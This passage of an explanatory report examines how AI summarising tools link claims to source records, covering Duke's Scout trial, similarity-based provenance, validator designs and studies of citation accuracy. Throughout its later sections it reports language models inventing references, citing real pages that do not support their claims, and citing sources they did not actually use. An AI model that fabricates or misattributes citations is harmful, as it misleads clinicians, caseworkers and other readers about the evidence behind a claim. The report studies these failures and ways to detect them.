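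Transplant surgery had six participants, emergency medicine had four, and the other five specialties had two each. These groups are too small to show, for example, whether Scout is less reliable for psychiatric records than for heart patients' records.

The trial didn't measure the quality of Scout's own summaries, because the evaluators scored documents that participants had been able to check and correct. It also compared those documents with the participants' own unaided work, and 13 of the 20 participants weren't attending physicians. The trial therefore doesn't support Ferranti's statement to Becker's Hospital Review that Scout's summaries are "as good or better than our senior clinicians", or the claim on the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's product page, *Meet Scout*, that users match the quality of expert outputs.

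### Why users felt less sure of their work

Participants rated their own performance in one item on the workload form, where higher numbers mean worse performance. The average rose from 20.09 without Scout to 24.89 with it, so participants thought they had done slightly worse with Scout, even though the evaluators scored their work at least as highly.

Gao and colleagues suggest several explanations. People who search a chart themselves become familiar with it, which may make them more confident in what they write. With Scout, they may feel less ownership of the result and, even with the evidence cards, have to trust a system whose reasoning they can't see. Participants' only training was a video and a 30-minute meeting, so the gap might also shrink with practice.

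The participants may have been right to feel less sure. Someone who has checked ten claims out of 37 knows less about the other 27 than someone who looked up all 37, even if every claim is correct. If so, the lower rating is a good sign, because a reviewer who feels some doubt is more likely to open a link.

If the gap depends on practice, it should have narrowed between a participant's first Scout case and their fifth. The researchers could check this with the surveys they already have. If it depends on familiarity with the chart, participants who opened more evidence cards should have felt more confident. Testing that would require a record of which cards each person opened.

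### A test of the links themselves

The trial compared working with Scout to working without it, so its results can't separate the effect of the citations from the effect of getting a quick draft. A version of Scout without citations might have saved as much time, or more, because participants would have had no links to click.

Gao and colleagues claim that the citations make checking easier and reduce errors by tying each claim to its source. Testing whether they make checking easier requires a comparison in which everyone gets the same text. Researchers could save a set of Scout's answers and give them to one group with working evidence cards and to another without. Both groups could still look things up in the ordinary record system.

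Some of those answers would need deliberate mistakes, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy. If every draft were correct, a clinician who checked nothing would produce as good a document as one who checked everything, so the two groups would score about the same even if the links were very useful. The main result would be how many planted mistakes each group caught and how long each group took. The mistakes should include omissions, because people who spend their time opening links may be less likely to ask what is missing. For safety, the test would have to use practice cases, not real patients.

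Testing the claim that citations reduce errors would require a different experiment. Scout would answer the same questions twice, once required to cite its sources and once not, and physicians would count the errors in both sets of answers before anyone corrected them.

### What staff ask for, and what they open

Duke also ran a pilot from late September to the end of December 2025, in which 213 staff from more than 20 specialties sent Scout 6,641 queries. A language model sorted the queries into overlapping categories, classing 54% as requests for summaries or broad chart review, 31% as quick lookups and 17% as registry entries or long forms. Users rated only 4.2% of the answers. Of those ratings, 62% were a 4 or 5 out of 5 and 14% were a 1, though people also used low ratings to report problems.

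The trial's tasks came with detailed templates, whereas a request to "summarise this patient" doesn't specify what is important. The good completeness scores may not apply to this kind of request, which is the kind staff make most often.

Duke has since made Scout much more widely available, opening it to 8,306 eligible accounts on 9 July 2026. Account holders first had to take a course of about 11 minutes. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, count 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks between September 2025 and early August 2026.

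Between May and July, Duke also phased out the option to search a patient's whole history and replaced it with a two-year window. Searches of the whole history had a median cost of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for searches of the last 30 days. Several of the trial's tasks depend on older facts, such as every heart operation a child has had, or the pregnancies and blood transfusions that can complicate a kidney transplant. Recent notes often repeat this history, but when they don't, a two-year search will miss it and the summary will be incomplete even if all its links work.

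Ferranti says the treating physician must validate what Scout provides. But Gao and colleagues don't report how often anyone in the trial or the pilot opened an evidence card, so their results can't show whether clinicians used the links to validate Scout's output.

Software can easily keep such a count. Emén, Torsvik and colleagues (2026), in *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views*, logged every click by 29 physicians using DigiTeam, a Norwegian tool whose summaries link to the clinical notes behind them. Each physician reviewed three complicated cases with 997 to 3,050 pages of notes. On average, they spent 24 minutes and opened 8.3 notes and 2.9 links per case. A physician had written most of the summaries, so readers may have seen less need to check them than they would with AI output. But they had no time limit and took four times as long per case as the Duke participants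 did with Scout. If Scout's users also opened about three links per answer, they would leave the links for roughly 34 of its 37 claims unopened.

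## How links are made and how they are lost

If clinicians open only about three of Scout's links per answer, it matters a great deal where those three lead, which depends partly on how the system makes its links. Software can search the records for a matching passage after the model writes the summary. The model can write the references itself as part of its text. Or software can number every passage in advance and reject any reference that doesn't match a numbered passage.

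### Finding a passage afterwards

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a tool that finds source passages by matching. Every sentence in the tool's summary of a patient's history is a passage link. When a clinician clicks one, the original note opens beside the summary, scrolled to a single highlighted sentence.

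The tool writes each summary sentence from one note and stores which note it used, so the matching only has to find the right sentence within that note. Software cuts the note into sentences. An embedding model called all-mpnet-base-v2 turns each one into a list of numbers, as retrieval software does with chunks, and does the same for the summary sentence. The software then compares the lists by *cosine similarity*:

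cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

The software links each summary sentence to the note sentence with the highest score. It classifies the summary sentence as "verified" if the score is 0.70 or more and "unverified" if it is lower, but the clinician can still click an unverified sentence. The researchers chose 0.70 during an internal clinical review of the matches and acknowledge that they didn't formally validate it.

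A search like this always finds a nearest sentence in the note, so it links even claims the model invented, and only the threshold distinguishes these from supported claims.

Parambath and colleagues tested the interface with 46 medical students, residents and attending physicians in video sessions of about 30 minutes. It scored an average of 86.25 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire. One participant said that seeing the exact line "makes it much easier to trust the summary".

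The study didn't measure how many errors participants found or how long they took to check a sentence, so it doesn't show whether the summaries deserved that trust. The two patient charts were synthetic, one for an ankle injury and one covering several years of outpatient care, and the researchers had refined the summaries using clinicians' feedback. Two of the three authors work at Abstractive Health, a company in New York, so an independent test would be useful.

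### Similar words, opposite meanings

Similarity is a poor test of support. Suppose a note contains "patient denies chest pain" and the summary contains "patient reports chest pain". A very simple way to turn both sentences into numbers is to count the words.

| | patient | denies | reports | chest | pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Summary | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three words match, so the top of the formula is 3. Each list has a length of √4, or 2, so the bottom is 4 and the score is 0.75. The two sentences contradict each other but would still pass a threshold of 0.70.

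Click to inspect uses embeddings, which take context into account rather than counting words. They could in principle tell these sentences apart, but published tests suggest that embedding models often fail to. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) tested the model that click to inspect uses. It gave "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax", but only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real", which agrees with it.

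They also used a search test built from pairs of contrasting questions, each with its own correct document. A model passes a pair only if it ranks the documents correctly for both questions. Guessing would pass 25% of pairs, and all-mpnet-base-v2 passed 8.1%. A model that ignores the negation can do worse than guessing because it ranks the same document first for both questions and gets one of them wrong.

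Embedding models also give high similarity scores to medical phrases with opposite meanings. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) report that three models scored "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" at 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96, and they warn that high similarity doesn't mean clinical equivalence. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), one model scored a sentence at 0.94 against its negation but only 0.82 against a paraphrase. None of these tests used click to inspect, so they don't show how often it classes a false sentence as verified.

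The link may still be useful when the label is wrong. If the summary wrongly states that the patient reported chest pain, the nearest sentence in the note is probably the one where the patient denies it. A clinician who clicks the link will see the contradiction, but one who relies on the "verified" label won't. (It's unclear how prominent the label was, since participants praised the absence of confidence indicators.) The simplest remedy is to keep the link and remove the label.

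Retraining the embedding model to handle negation can make it worse at general search. Truong and colleagues trained a version on sentences with negations and hedges, which cut the score for the "hoax" pair to 0.39 and raised the pass rate on paired questions to about 41%, but its score on general search tests fell from 43 to 36. It may be better to use one tool to find the passages and another to assess them. Xu and colleagues' display uses similarity and shared words to find candidate sentences, then uses a language model to label the claim as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence.

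### References that the model writes

A system can also get references without matching. A developer who uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, can ask in the prompt for a quotation and a page number beside each claim. This takes little work to build, and the model produces the reference while the records are still in its prompt. But the model may change a word of the quotation or make up the page number.

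A reference in a summary doesn't link to its source record until someone adds software to look it up. The developer Matt Yeung has described a stricter design called Deterministic Quoting. According to the programmer Simon Willison, it guarantees that quotations are copied word for word from the source text, but it takes complex code to build.

### Numbering the passages first

The most dependable links come from a closed list. Scout's item IDs work roughly like this, and the full procedure has five steps.

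1. **Number the records on arrival.** Each record gets an identifier that nobody will reuse, and so does each sentence or data value in it. The ledger's February line might be R3.2.
2. **Freeze a copy.** The system stores the record as it stands, with the date and a *hash*, a short code that software computes from the content. Changing even one character of the record gives a different hash.
3. **Restrict the model's references.** The model receives the numbered passages and must return each claim with one or more of their identifiers, or with an exact quotation.
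4. **Reject everything else.** A validator, which is ordinary software and not a language model, looks up each identifier in the list and each quotation in the stored text.
5. **Show the stored passage.** When the reviewer clicks, the software fetches the words from the frozen copy and ignores any version that the model typed.

In the rent dispute, the validator would have rejected claim 4's link because the list contains no record 7. The validator has to check each identifier against the list of passages that the model received for that summary. In a hospital, for example, an identifier from another patient's chart may well exist in the database, so a validator that searched the whole database would accept it.

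Quotations need more care than identifiers. Line breaks and curly quotation marks often differ between copies of the same text, so the validator has to ignore those differences, but it mustn't ignore a word such as "not". A very short quotation can pass the check without locating anything. For example, the word "February" appears in all three records of the rent file.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic offers part of this procedure as a Claude feature called Citations. The developer sends the documents along with the question, and Anthropic's software splits the documents into sentences. Claude's answer comes back in pieces, each of which can have citations. A citation to a plain text document contains the document's number, the cited passage and its position. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Citations*, the model writes its citations in a standard format, which software then converts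 into locations and text. The model therefore chooses the passage, but software supplies the quoted text.

In May 2026 Anthropic described these citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". Anthropic also reports, in sample code for the feature, that in its own tests the citations had higher recall and precision than references requested in the prompt.

The guarantee covers only the citations that appear. When a developer asks for a list of facts, such as a patient's date of birth and blood group, Anthropic doesn't guarantee that each one will have a value or a citation. If the prompt asks only for structured data, the answer may have few or no citations and no error message, so the developer's own software has to count them.

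Some material can't be cited. Developers can send Claude background notes about a document, which the model reads but can't cite. If a hospital put a patient's allergies there, the summary could mention them without a link. The feature also can't cite a scanned document unless the file contains text that software can extract. Many case files consist largely of scanned letters, so the office would first have to run software that reads text from images. If that software misreads "3 March" as "8 March", the link will show the wrong date, so the reviewer should see the image of the page beside the text.

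### Filling in the value as well as the link

When the source data is in tables, software can fill in the values instead of the model. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called SymGen, in which the model receives data in named fields and writes a field's name wherever its value should go. In the rent summary, the model might write "Ms Doyle paid (ledger, February, received) for February". Software then replaces the bracketed text with £450 and links the number to the field.

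Unlike the other methods, this one secures derivation for the value. If somebody changed the ledger entry to £540 and ran the software again, the figure in the sentence would also change. The method can also handle simple reasoning. For the claim that Ms Doyle owes £450 on the ledger, the model can write an expression that subtracts one field from another, and the reviewer can trace the result back to both fields.

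Torroba Hennigen and colleagues checked the references in 20 summaries of basketball games. When the model wrote field names, at least 99.5% of its references were to the right field. For comparison, they had software search finished summaries for each value in the data and link every occurrence to that value's field. Only 35% to 46% of those links were right, because the same number can appear in many fields of a basketball table. The £900 in the rent file is a small example of this problem. The software's matching was crude, and a method that also used the surrounding words should do better.

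The researchers then asked 60 people to decide whether summaries agreed with the data. Each person saw two summaries with links and two without. In the faulty summaries, the researchers had replaced one reference with another whose value was within two units of the right one. With links, people decided 20% faster, felt 5% more confident and found the task 14% easier, but they were no more likely to spot an error.

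Working faster without missing more errors is a benefit. The extra confidence is harder to justify, because people's judgements were no more accurate. The links could have exposed every planted error, because pointing at a wrong number showed which field it came from. Perhaps people used the links to find each number in the table faster and paid little attention to the field's name.

SymGen can't prevent errors in the words around a value. If the model picks the amount due instead of the amount received, the summary will state that Ms Doyle paid £900 for February, with a working link to the £900 that was due. SymGen also needs data in fields, so it would help with the ledger and laboratory results but not with the phone note.

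### Checks before publication

Authors can run the same kind of check on their own writing. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026), a paper on software that scores AI systems, describes a *citation ledger* for the study's scoring criteria. Every figure taken from another paper needed a verbatim quotation, with its location, from a fixed version of that paper. Software checked the ledger and blocked publication until every claim had a quotation.

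Five of the 15 claims in the first draft failed. The source contradicted one, and the other four were broader than the evidence. Gozel had read the papers and written carefully, with no deadline. Fifteen claims by one author can't establish a general error rate, but they suggest that people who know their sources still make claims the sources don't support.

A search for matching text can't detect exaggeration, so Gozel probably discovered some of these failures by looking for a sentence to support each figure and finding only a weaker one. An AI system might benefit from a similar order, where the model has to select its quotation before it writes the claim.

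Code can also build the whole list of permitted sources. *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PaperClaw, a system that runs research projects and writes them up. PaperClaw compiles its bibliography from public indexes of academic papers. A validator looks up each entry by its identifier in one index and by its title in another, then labels it verified, mismatch, not found or unknown. Only validated entries reach the model that writes the paper.

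Ye and colleagues used this procedure for their own bibliography, but one system in their comparison table has a question mark where its citation should be. Typesetting software usually prints a question mark when it can't find an entry. If that happened here, the link from the table to the bibliography broke, though the bibliography itself was sound.

### What the methods guarantee

A closed list with a validator guarantees that the passage exists and that the reviewer sees its exact words. Unchecked references guarantee neither.

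| How the system makes the link | Passage certain to exist | Words shown are exact | Claim certain to come from the passage | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software matches a passage afterwards | Yes | Yes | No | An invented claim gets the nearest passage |
| Model writes the reference, with no check | No | No | No | An invented reference |
| Model chooses from numbered passages | Yes | Yes | No | A real passage that doesn't support the claim |
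| Software fills in the value from a field | Yes | Yes | For the value only | The right value in a false sentence |

No method in the table guarantees that a linked record supports the summary's claim, so a person or an automated checker still has to judge that. The methods also cannot show when a summary has left something out, such as Mr Harker's denial.

An exact quotation can also mislead out of context. "Boiler broke down on 10 January" looks like proof when highlighted on its own, although it is only Ms Doyle's account. The display should therefore include the quotation with a few lines on either side of it, the kind of record, its date and the speaker.

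### Links lost while the system writes

Even a well-designed link can break at several points, starting when software splits the documents. Suppose an asylum interviewer asks "Were you ever arrested?" and the claimant answers "No". If the software splits the transcript into sentences, the link may open a passage that contains only "No". *Click to inspect* splits notes at line breaks and bullet points, so "breast cancer" could be separated from the heading "Family history" above it.

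The remedy is to split the text by meaning. For transcripts, Anthropic recommends that developers supply their own blocks of text, which the software leaves whole, so a question can stay with its answer. Headings should be kept with the passages below them. The link should store a position in the frozen record as well as a chunk number, because changing the chunk size later would make chunk 12 a different passage.

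Long charts cause a second kind of loss. When a chart is too long for one prompt, a system may summarise each part and then summarise the summaries. The model that writes the final text never receives the original notes, so it can cite only the earlier AI summaries. A reviewer who opens such a link will find text that agrees with the claim, even if both are wrong.

To keep links from being lost when a summary is built from partial summaries, each partial summary has to include the identifiers of the original passages, and the final summary has to keep them. The validator can reject any identifier that wasn't in the partial summaries, and clicking a link should take the reviewer to the original passage. Someone should also compare the final claim with that passage, because "possible pneumonia" can become "pneumonia" when it is summarized repeatedly.

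Click to inspect avoids part of the problem by never combining notes in one sentence, but this means the tool couldn't write that a patient's potassium rose from 4.4 to 5.6 if the two results were in different notes.

Links also fail when a summary sentence combines several claims. Xu and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which Hurricane Harvey strengthens over unusually warm water and reaches Texas as a Category 5 storm. The sources support the claim about the water but describe a Category 4 storm at landfall. A single link to the passage about the water would make the whole sentence look correct. Click to inspect is vulnerable to this error because it shows only the best match, even when the summary sentence draws on several sentences in the note.

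Xu and colleagues use a language model to split each sentence into separate claims and then find evidence for each one. The claims must keep hedges and attributions such as "Ms Doyle says", or they will differ from what the summary said.

### Links lost after the summary is finished

If a record changes, a link that stores only a position can open the wrong words without warning. Suppose a link to Mr Harker's denial stores the character positions of "I first heard of a fault on 3 March." Someone then adds "Dear Sir," and a space to the start of the stored letter, which moves the rest of the text along by ten characters. The same link now opens "February. I first heard of a fault o", which cuts off the date.

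The system should therefore never overwrite a record. Each amendment should create a new version, and each link should include the identifier and hash of the version used, so that software can detect a mismatch before displaying anything.

Frozen copies can also hide corrections. If a laboratory corrects a potassium result from 5.6 to 4.6, a doctor who opens the old version will find 5.6, matching the summary, and may treat a problem the patient doesn't have. The link should open the version used for the summary and show that a newer one exists, with the new value. The system should also flag the summary for rewriting.

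Gozel took both precautions with findings about evaluation software. Each finding named a version, a file and a hash, and on the day of submission Gozel compared every finding with the current releases. Three pieces of text had changed in the part of one package under study, but no finding needed revision.

Access restrictions can also block a link. A caseworker may not be allowed to open a claimant's medical report, or a court may order the removal of a witness's name. If the link fails without giving a reason, the caseworker can't tell a restricted record from an invented one. It would be more serious if the system showed a stored quotation to someone who isn't allowed to read the record.

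The system should check permission every time someone opens a link, and keep the quoted passage in the record store instead of copying it into the summary. When it refuses access, it should confirm that the record exists and name the person who can open it, unless the record's existence is confidential. A claim in the summary may need the same protection, since "the medical report describes burn scars" reveals the content without any link. A redacted copy needs its own version number, because removing a name moves the text after it.

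If the organisation has to erase a record, it can delete the content and keep the identifier, with the date and reason for the deletion. Nobody can then check the claim against the record, so the summary should show that the source was deleted.

Links are probably most often lost when someone copies the summary into another document. If a caseworker pastes two paragraphs into a decision letter, for example, the links turn into plain numbers in brackets. With Anthropic's feature, even the underlying document numbers can't be relied on later, because they only give a document's position in a single request. The same record may be document 1 in one request and document 4 in the next. A reviewer then can't use the citation to find the source, even though the citation was not made up.

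Software can prevent this by exporting each reference in a form a person could follow without the original system, such as "Letter from Mr Harker, 11 March, second sentence, version 1". If the new system can open links, the export should also include the permanent identifier. If neither is possible, it's better to remove the bracketed numbers.

Copying can also turn a summary into a source record. If a doctor pastes an AI summary into a patient's chart, a later summary may cite it. The system should mark the pasted text as AI-written and follow its identifiers back to the original notes. Text without identifiers shouldn't count as evidence for a new claim.

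### What to show when there is no link

Existing tools handle missing links differently. SymGen prints "undefined" when it can't fill in a field, which happened in at most 4% of the biographies and basketball reports in its tests. Click to inspect offers its best match even when it is weak. Gozel's ledger stops publication. A hospital or tribunal often can't wait for every link to work, so the reviewer needs to know why a link failed. PaperClaw's four labels are a good starting point because they distinguish a source that doesn't exist from one the software couldn't check.

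| What happened | What the reviewer should see |
|---|---|
| The model gave no passage | "No source given" |
| The identifier or quotation failed the check | "Source not found", without the failed reference |
| The record has changed | The version used, with a notice of the newer one |
| The reviewer may not open the record | "Access restricted", with a person to ask |
| The check couldn't run | "Not checked" |
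| The system calculated the claim | The calculation, with a link to each figure in it |

One of the 26 claims in Gozel's final ledger had a similar label, marking it as the author's own arithmetic rather than a figure from a source.

The system might prompt the model once more for a passage before it shows "no source given". It shouldn't keep prompting until a passage passes validation, because the validator only checks that the passage exists, and after enough attempts the model may return a real passage that has nothing to do with the claim.

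Deleting every claim without a link would leave some relevant facts out of the summary. If the software removed claim 5 from the rent summary, the tribunal officer might never learn that there are children in the flat. If it kept the claim and marked it "no source given", the officer could check the file or ask Ms Doyle.

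## What references written by the model are worth

Many AI systems have no validator, so the reviewer sees whatever reference the model wrote. That reference may name a source that doesn't exist, a real source that doesn't support the claim, or a source that supports the claim but that the model didn't use. Researchers have measured all three failures, mostly with references to medical papers and web pages. None of the experiments below used a case file, so their failure rates don't apply directly to case files, though the causes probably do.

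### Why an invented reference looks right

A language model learns the form of a reference from the many reference lists in its training text: a few surnames with initials, a title in the vocabulary of the field, a journal, a year, a volume and some page numbers. When a user asks for a reference, the model writes each part as a likely continuation of the parts before it. The result is usually the real reference if many training texts cite the paper, but if few do, the model may combine parts of references to several similar papers. A reader can't tell the two apart by looking, because they have the same form.

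Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, found errors that fit this explanation, although they didn't investigate the cause. They asked GPT-5 for references on bone and joint surgery. It often merged the titles of similar studies, and its author lists sometimes included people who had worked on related research. Some PMIDs, the numbers that identify papers in the medical index PubMed, were wrong by a single digit. When the journal was wrong, the volume and page numbers were often wrong too. GPT-5 seemed to cite well-known studies with distinctive titles correctly more often.

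### Papers that don't exist

Switching off search is the cleanest way to test what a model can cite from training alone. In March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi did this with three models for *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026). They asked each model for ten recent references on each of ten topics in the intensive care of brain injuries and told it not to invent any. Two specialists then looked up all 300 references without knowing which model had written them.

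| Model | References with any error | References to papers that don't exist |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 50% |

A few accurate references are weak evidence that the rest are accurate. All ten of Grok-4's references on raised pressure in the skull were accurate, but nine of its ten on brain monitoring were invented.

The models left out the identifier for 54% of the invented references and 26% of the others, so a missing identifier is a weak warning sign. A working identifier doesn't prove that a reference is real, because three of the 85 invented references had one. To catch those three, software has to check that the title and authors of the work the identifier opens match those in the reference.

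Bernstein and colleagues tested GPT-5 with search available, which is closer to ordinary use. They turned 70 recommendations from four surgical guidelines into questions, and five medical students each put all 70 to the model. It produced 2,736 references. Only 49.34% were correct in all seven details that the students checked, and only 8% of the answers contained no faulty reference.

The students classed 195 references (7.13%) as invented, which may be slightly too many because they counted any study missing from PubMed. Another 1,191 (44%) named a real study but had at least one detail wrong. A wrong page number hardly matters to a person searching by title, but a wrong PMID matters for linking because software can turn the PMID directly into a link. The PMID was the detail most often wrong, in 37% of references.

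These results don't show that GPT-5 invents fewer references than GPT-5.3. Seifi and Seyfi turned search off and asked for papers from 2020 onwards, which a model has had less chance to learn. Bernstein and colleagues left search on but didn't record when GPT-5 used it, and only one student graded each answer.

Early models invented references more often. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes the first systematic study, which found in 2023 that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were invented, often with real authors attached to fictitious titles. Progress since then has been uneven, and *GhostCite* (2026) reports rates of invalid references from 14% to 95% across 13 models. Some of these references end up in published work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) finds that they make up a modest share of the references in many papers rather than a large share in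 a few.

### What searching changes

When a system can search, the details of a real source are in the model's prompt, so the model can copy them, which is much easier than composing them. But the model can still compose a reference from its training unless software restricts it to sources that the search returned.

A comparison of five tools shows how large the difference can be. In April 2025, Kang, Yuan and colleagues (2026, *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*) asked the free version of each tool ten questions from parents about surgery for hypospadias, a condition in which a boy's urethra opens in the wrong place. One of the five, OpenEvidence, is a specialised medical tool that answers from published research, and the other four are general chatbots.

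| Tool | References | Fully verifiable | Invented | A guideline with no details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 47 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 3 | 0 | 34 |
| DeepSeek | 39 | 4 | 13 | 20 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 33 | 5 | 5 | 21 |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 17 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

(The remaining references were partly verifiable or missing.)

Gemini invented no references, but only because it rarely named anything specific. Most of its references mentioned a guideline without enough detail to find the passage, so a parent had almost nothing to open. A low rate of invention is therefore reassuring only if the references are also specific. OpenEvidence's references were both specific and seldom invented, but the study compared five quite different products on only ten questions, so it can't establish how much of OpenEvidence's lead came from retrieval.

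*GhostCite* found no consistent benefit from ordinary web search. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten search-enabled systems cited, and between 5% and 18% didn't open. They looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they classed the page as real but gone. If it had none, they classed the address as invented. By this measure, 3% to 13% of the addresses were invented. They regard these rates as lower bounds, but some may be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented.

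Whether failed addresses are dead or invented gives some evidence of how a system produced them. For four OpenAI models with search, every failed address was missing from the archive, which suggests that the models made those addresses up. For OpenAI's deep research tool, which runs many searches and writes a long report, 65% of the failed addresses had belonged to real pages that had since disappeared, which a stale search index would explain. Google's deep research tool had the highest rate of invented addresses, at 13%.

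Rao and colleagues also built a checker, 83 lines of code that test whether an address opens and, if not, whether the archive has a copy. They let three models call it while writing. The share of failed addresses dropped from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker couldn't classify another 10% to 20%, mostly because websites blocked it or charged for access. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the checker but kept proposing addresses the checker had already flagged, in some cases for 14 rounds. It's safer to have software remove a failed reference than to ask the model to do so.

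### Real sources that don't support the claim

Checking that a link opens is only the first step in checking a reference. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports with references. Software then paired each sentence with the pages it cited and fetched those pages. A language model judged whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's factual claims.

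| Model | Page opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

These are six of the 11 leading commercial models in the test, including the best and the worst on support. With GPT-5.4, a reader who clicked a reference would nearly always reach a relevant page, but for about half the claims the page wouldn't contain the facts. A reviewer who checked only that the page was on the right subject would miss this.

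The true rates of support are probably somewhat higher. The software applied a reference at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence that had none, including sentences the model may not have meant it to cover. The judge also counted claims as unsupported when it was uncertain about them. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. These choices affect the measured rates more than the models' ranking.

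When the researchers raised the number of times two models could use their search tools from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while at least 92% of the pages still opened and were on topic. The researchers suggest that a model with more pages in its prompt is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong page. If so, a patient chart with a thousand pages of notes would be riskier than the three-record rent file, although they didn't test private documents.

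Earlier models had the same problem. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a system built to measure it. The software writes medical questions based on web pages, collects a model's answers and references, splits each answer into statements and checks each statement against the sources. *Generating Medical Errors* (Stanford HAI, 2024), by four of the team, reports the first results, from tests of five models on 1,200 questions. With web search, GPT-4 no longer had a problem with invalid web addresses, but its sources failed to support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

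Two of the errors show why somebody has to read the source. GPT-4 wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, and cited a study that had found the opposite. It also recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction, but the source it cited covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less energy. A search for matching words would probably have accepted both references.

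The support rates of 70% for GPT-4 and 48% for GPT-5.4 can't be compared directly, because SourceCheckup counted a statement as supported if any source in the answer supported it, whereas Onweller and colleagues scored each source separately. Onweller and colleagues also had their models write long reports on harder questions. In both studies, getting references to open was much easier than getting them to support the claim.

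### Testing whether the model used the source

Even when a reference supports a statement, the model may not have derived the statement from it. In experiments, Wallat and colleagues tested for this by changing the documents and observing the output, while Van Dort and Heuss examined the model's internal workings.

Wallat and colleagues argue that a citation with derivation should pass two tests. Changing the relevant fact in the cited document should change either the answer or the evidence the model uses for it, as with the rent of £850 in the altered ledger. Adding irrelevant text elsewhere should not change the citation. Their experiment with Command R+ used the second test by planting phrases from the model's answers in other documents.

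The planted phrase reappeared in the new answer in 63% to 70% of cases. The model cited random documents for the phrase in 12% of cases, relevant documents it had not previously cited in 57%, and documents it had cited for some other fact in 55%.

The paper's summary overstates the result by describing up to 57% of citations as unfaithful. The experiment measured how often the model cited a document after somebody had planted the answer in it, not how many of the original citations were unfaithful. The gap between 12% and 57% also suggests that the model wasn't only matching phrases, because the random documents contained the phrase too. The model seems to have also required the rest of the document to be on the subject.

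Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose inner workings researchers can inspect. They told it to cite the document it was given if the document was relevant, and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda," and once with a distractor, a random factual sentence with the same structure.

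After the word "Kampala" in its answer, the model either opens a square bracket to start a citation or writes a full stop. It gives each option a numerical score, and the bracket's score minus the full stop's measures how strongly it leans towards citing. The researchers then used *activation patching*. They copied the model's internal values at one point from one run into the other, let the model continue, and measured how far its preference moved:

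effect = (patched − distractor) / (relevant − distractor)

Suppose the preference is +4 with the relevant document and −2 with the distractor. If copying one set of values into the distractor run raises the preference to +1, the effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so those values restore half the difference. Repeating this throughout the model shows which parts the citation depends on.

The word "Uganda" in the question was one of the most important points. The question was identical in both runs, but swapping the internal values at that word was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model marks a name in the question if the same name appears in the document, and that this mark later prompts the citation. The values at the answer itself were not among the most decisive, although we would expect them to be if the model cited the document because it took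 the answer from it.

They could also change whether the model cited a source without much effect on its answers. Increasing the strength of the parts they had identified by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening another set of parts removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. This suggests that writing the answer and deciding whether to cite are partly separate processes.

The experiment can't show that the answers came from memory, because the researchers didn't trace how the model produced them. The distractors also made name matching an unusually good strategy, since the relevant document was normally the only one that named Uganda. A harder test would use a distractor such as "Uganda borders Kenya", where the name matches but the fact is missing. The model also did very badly on the 6,808 questions that required more than one document. It cited exactly the right set in 0.1%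 of cases, and the adjustment raised this only to 2.4%.

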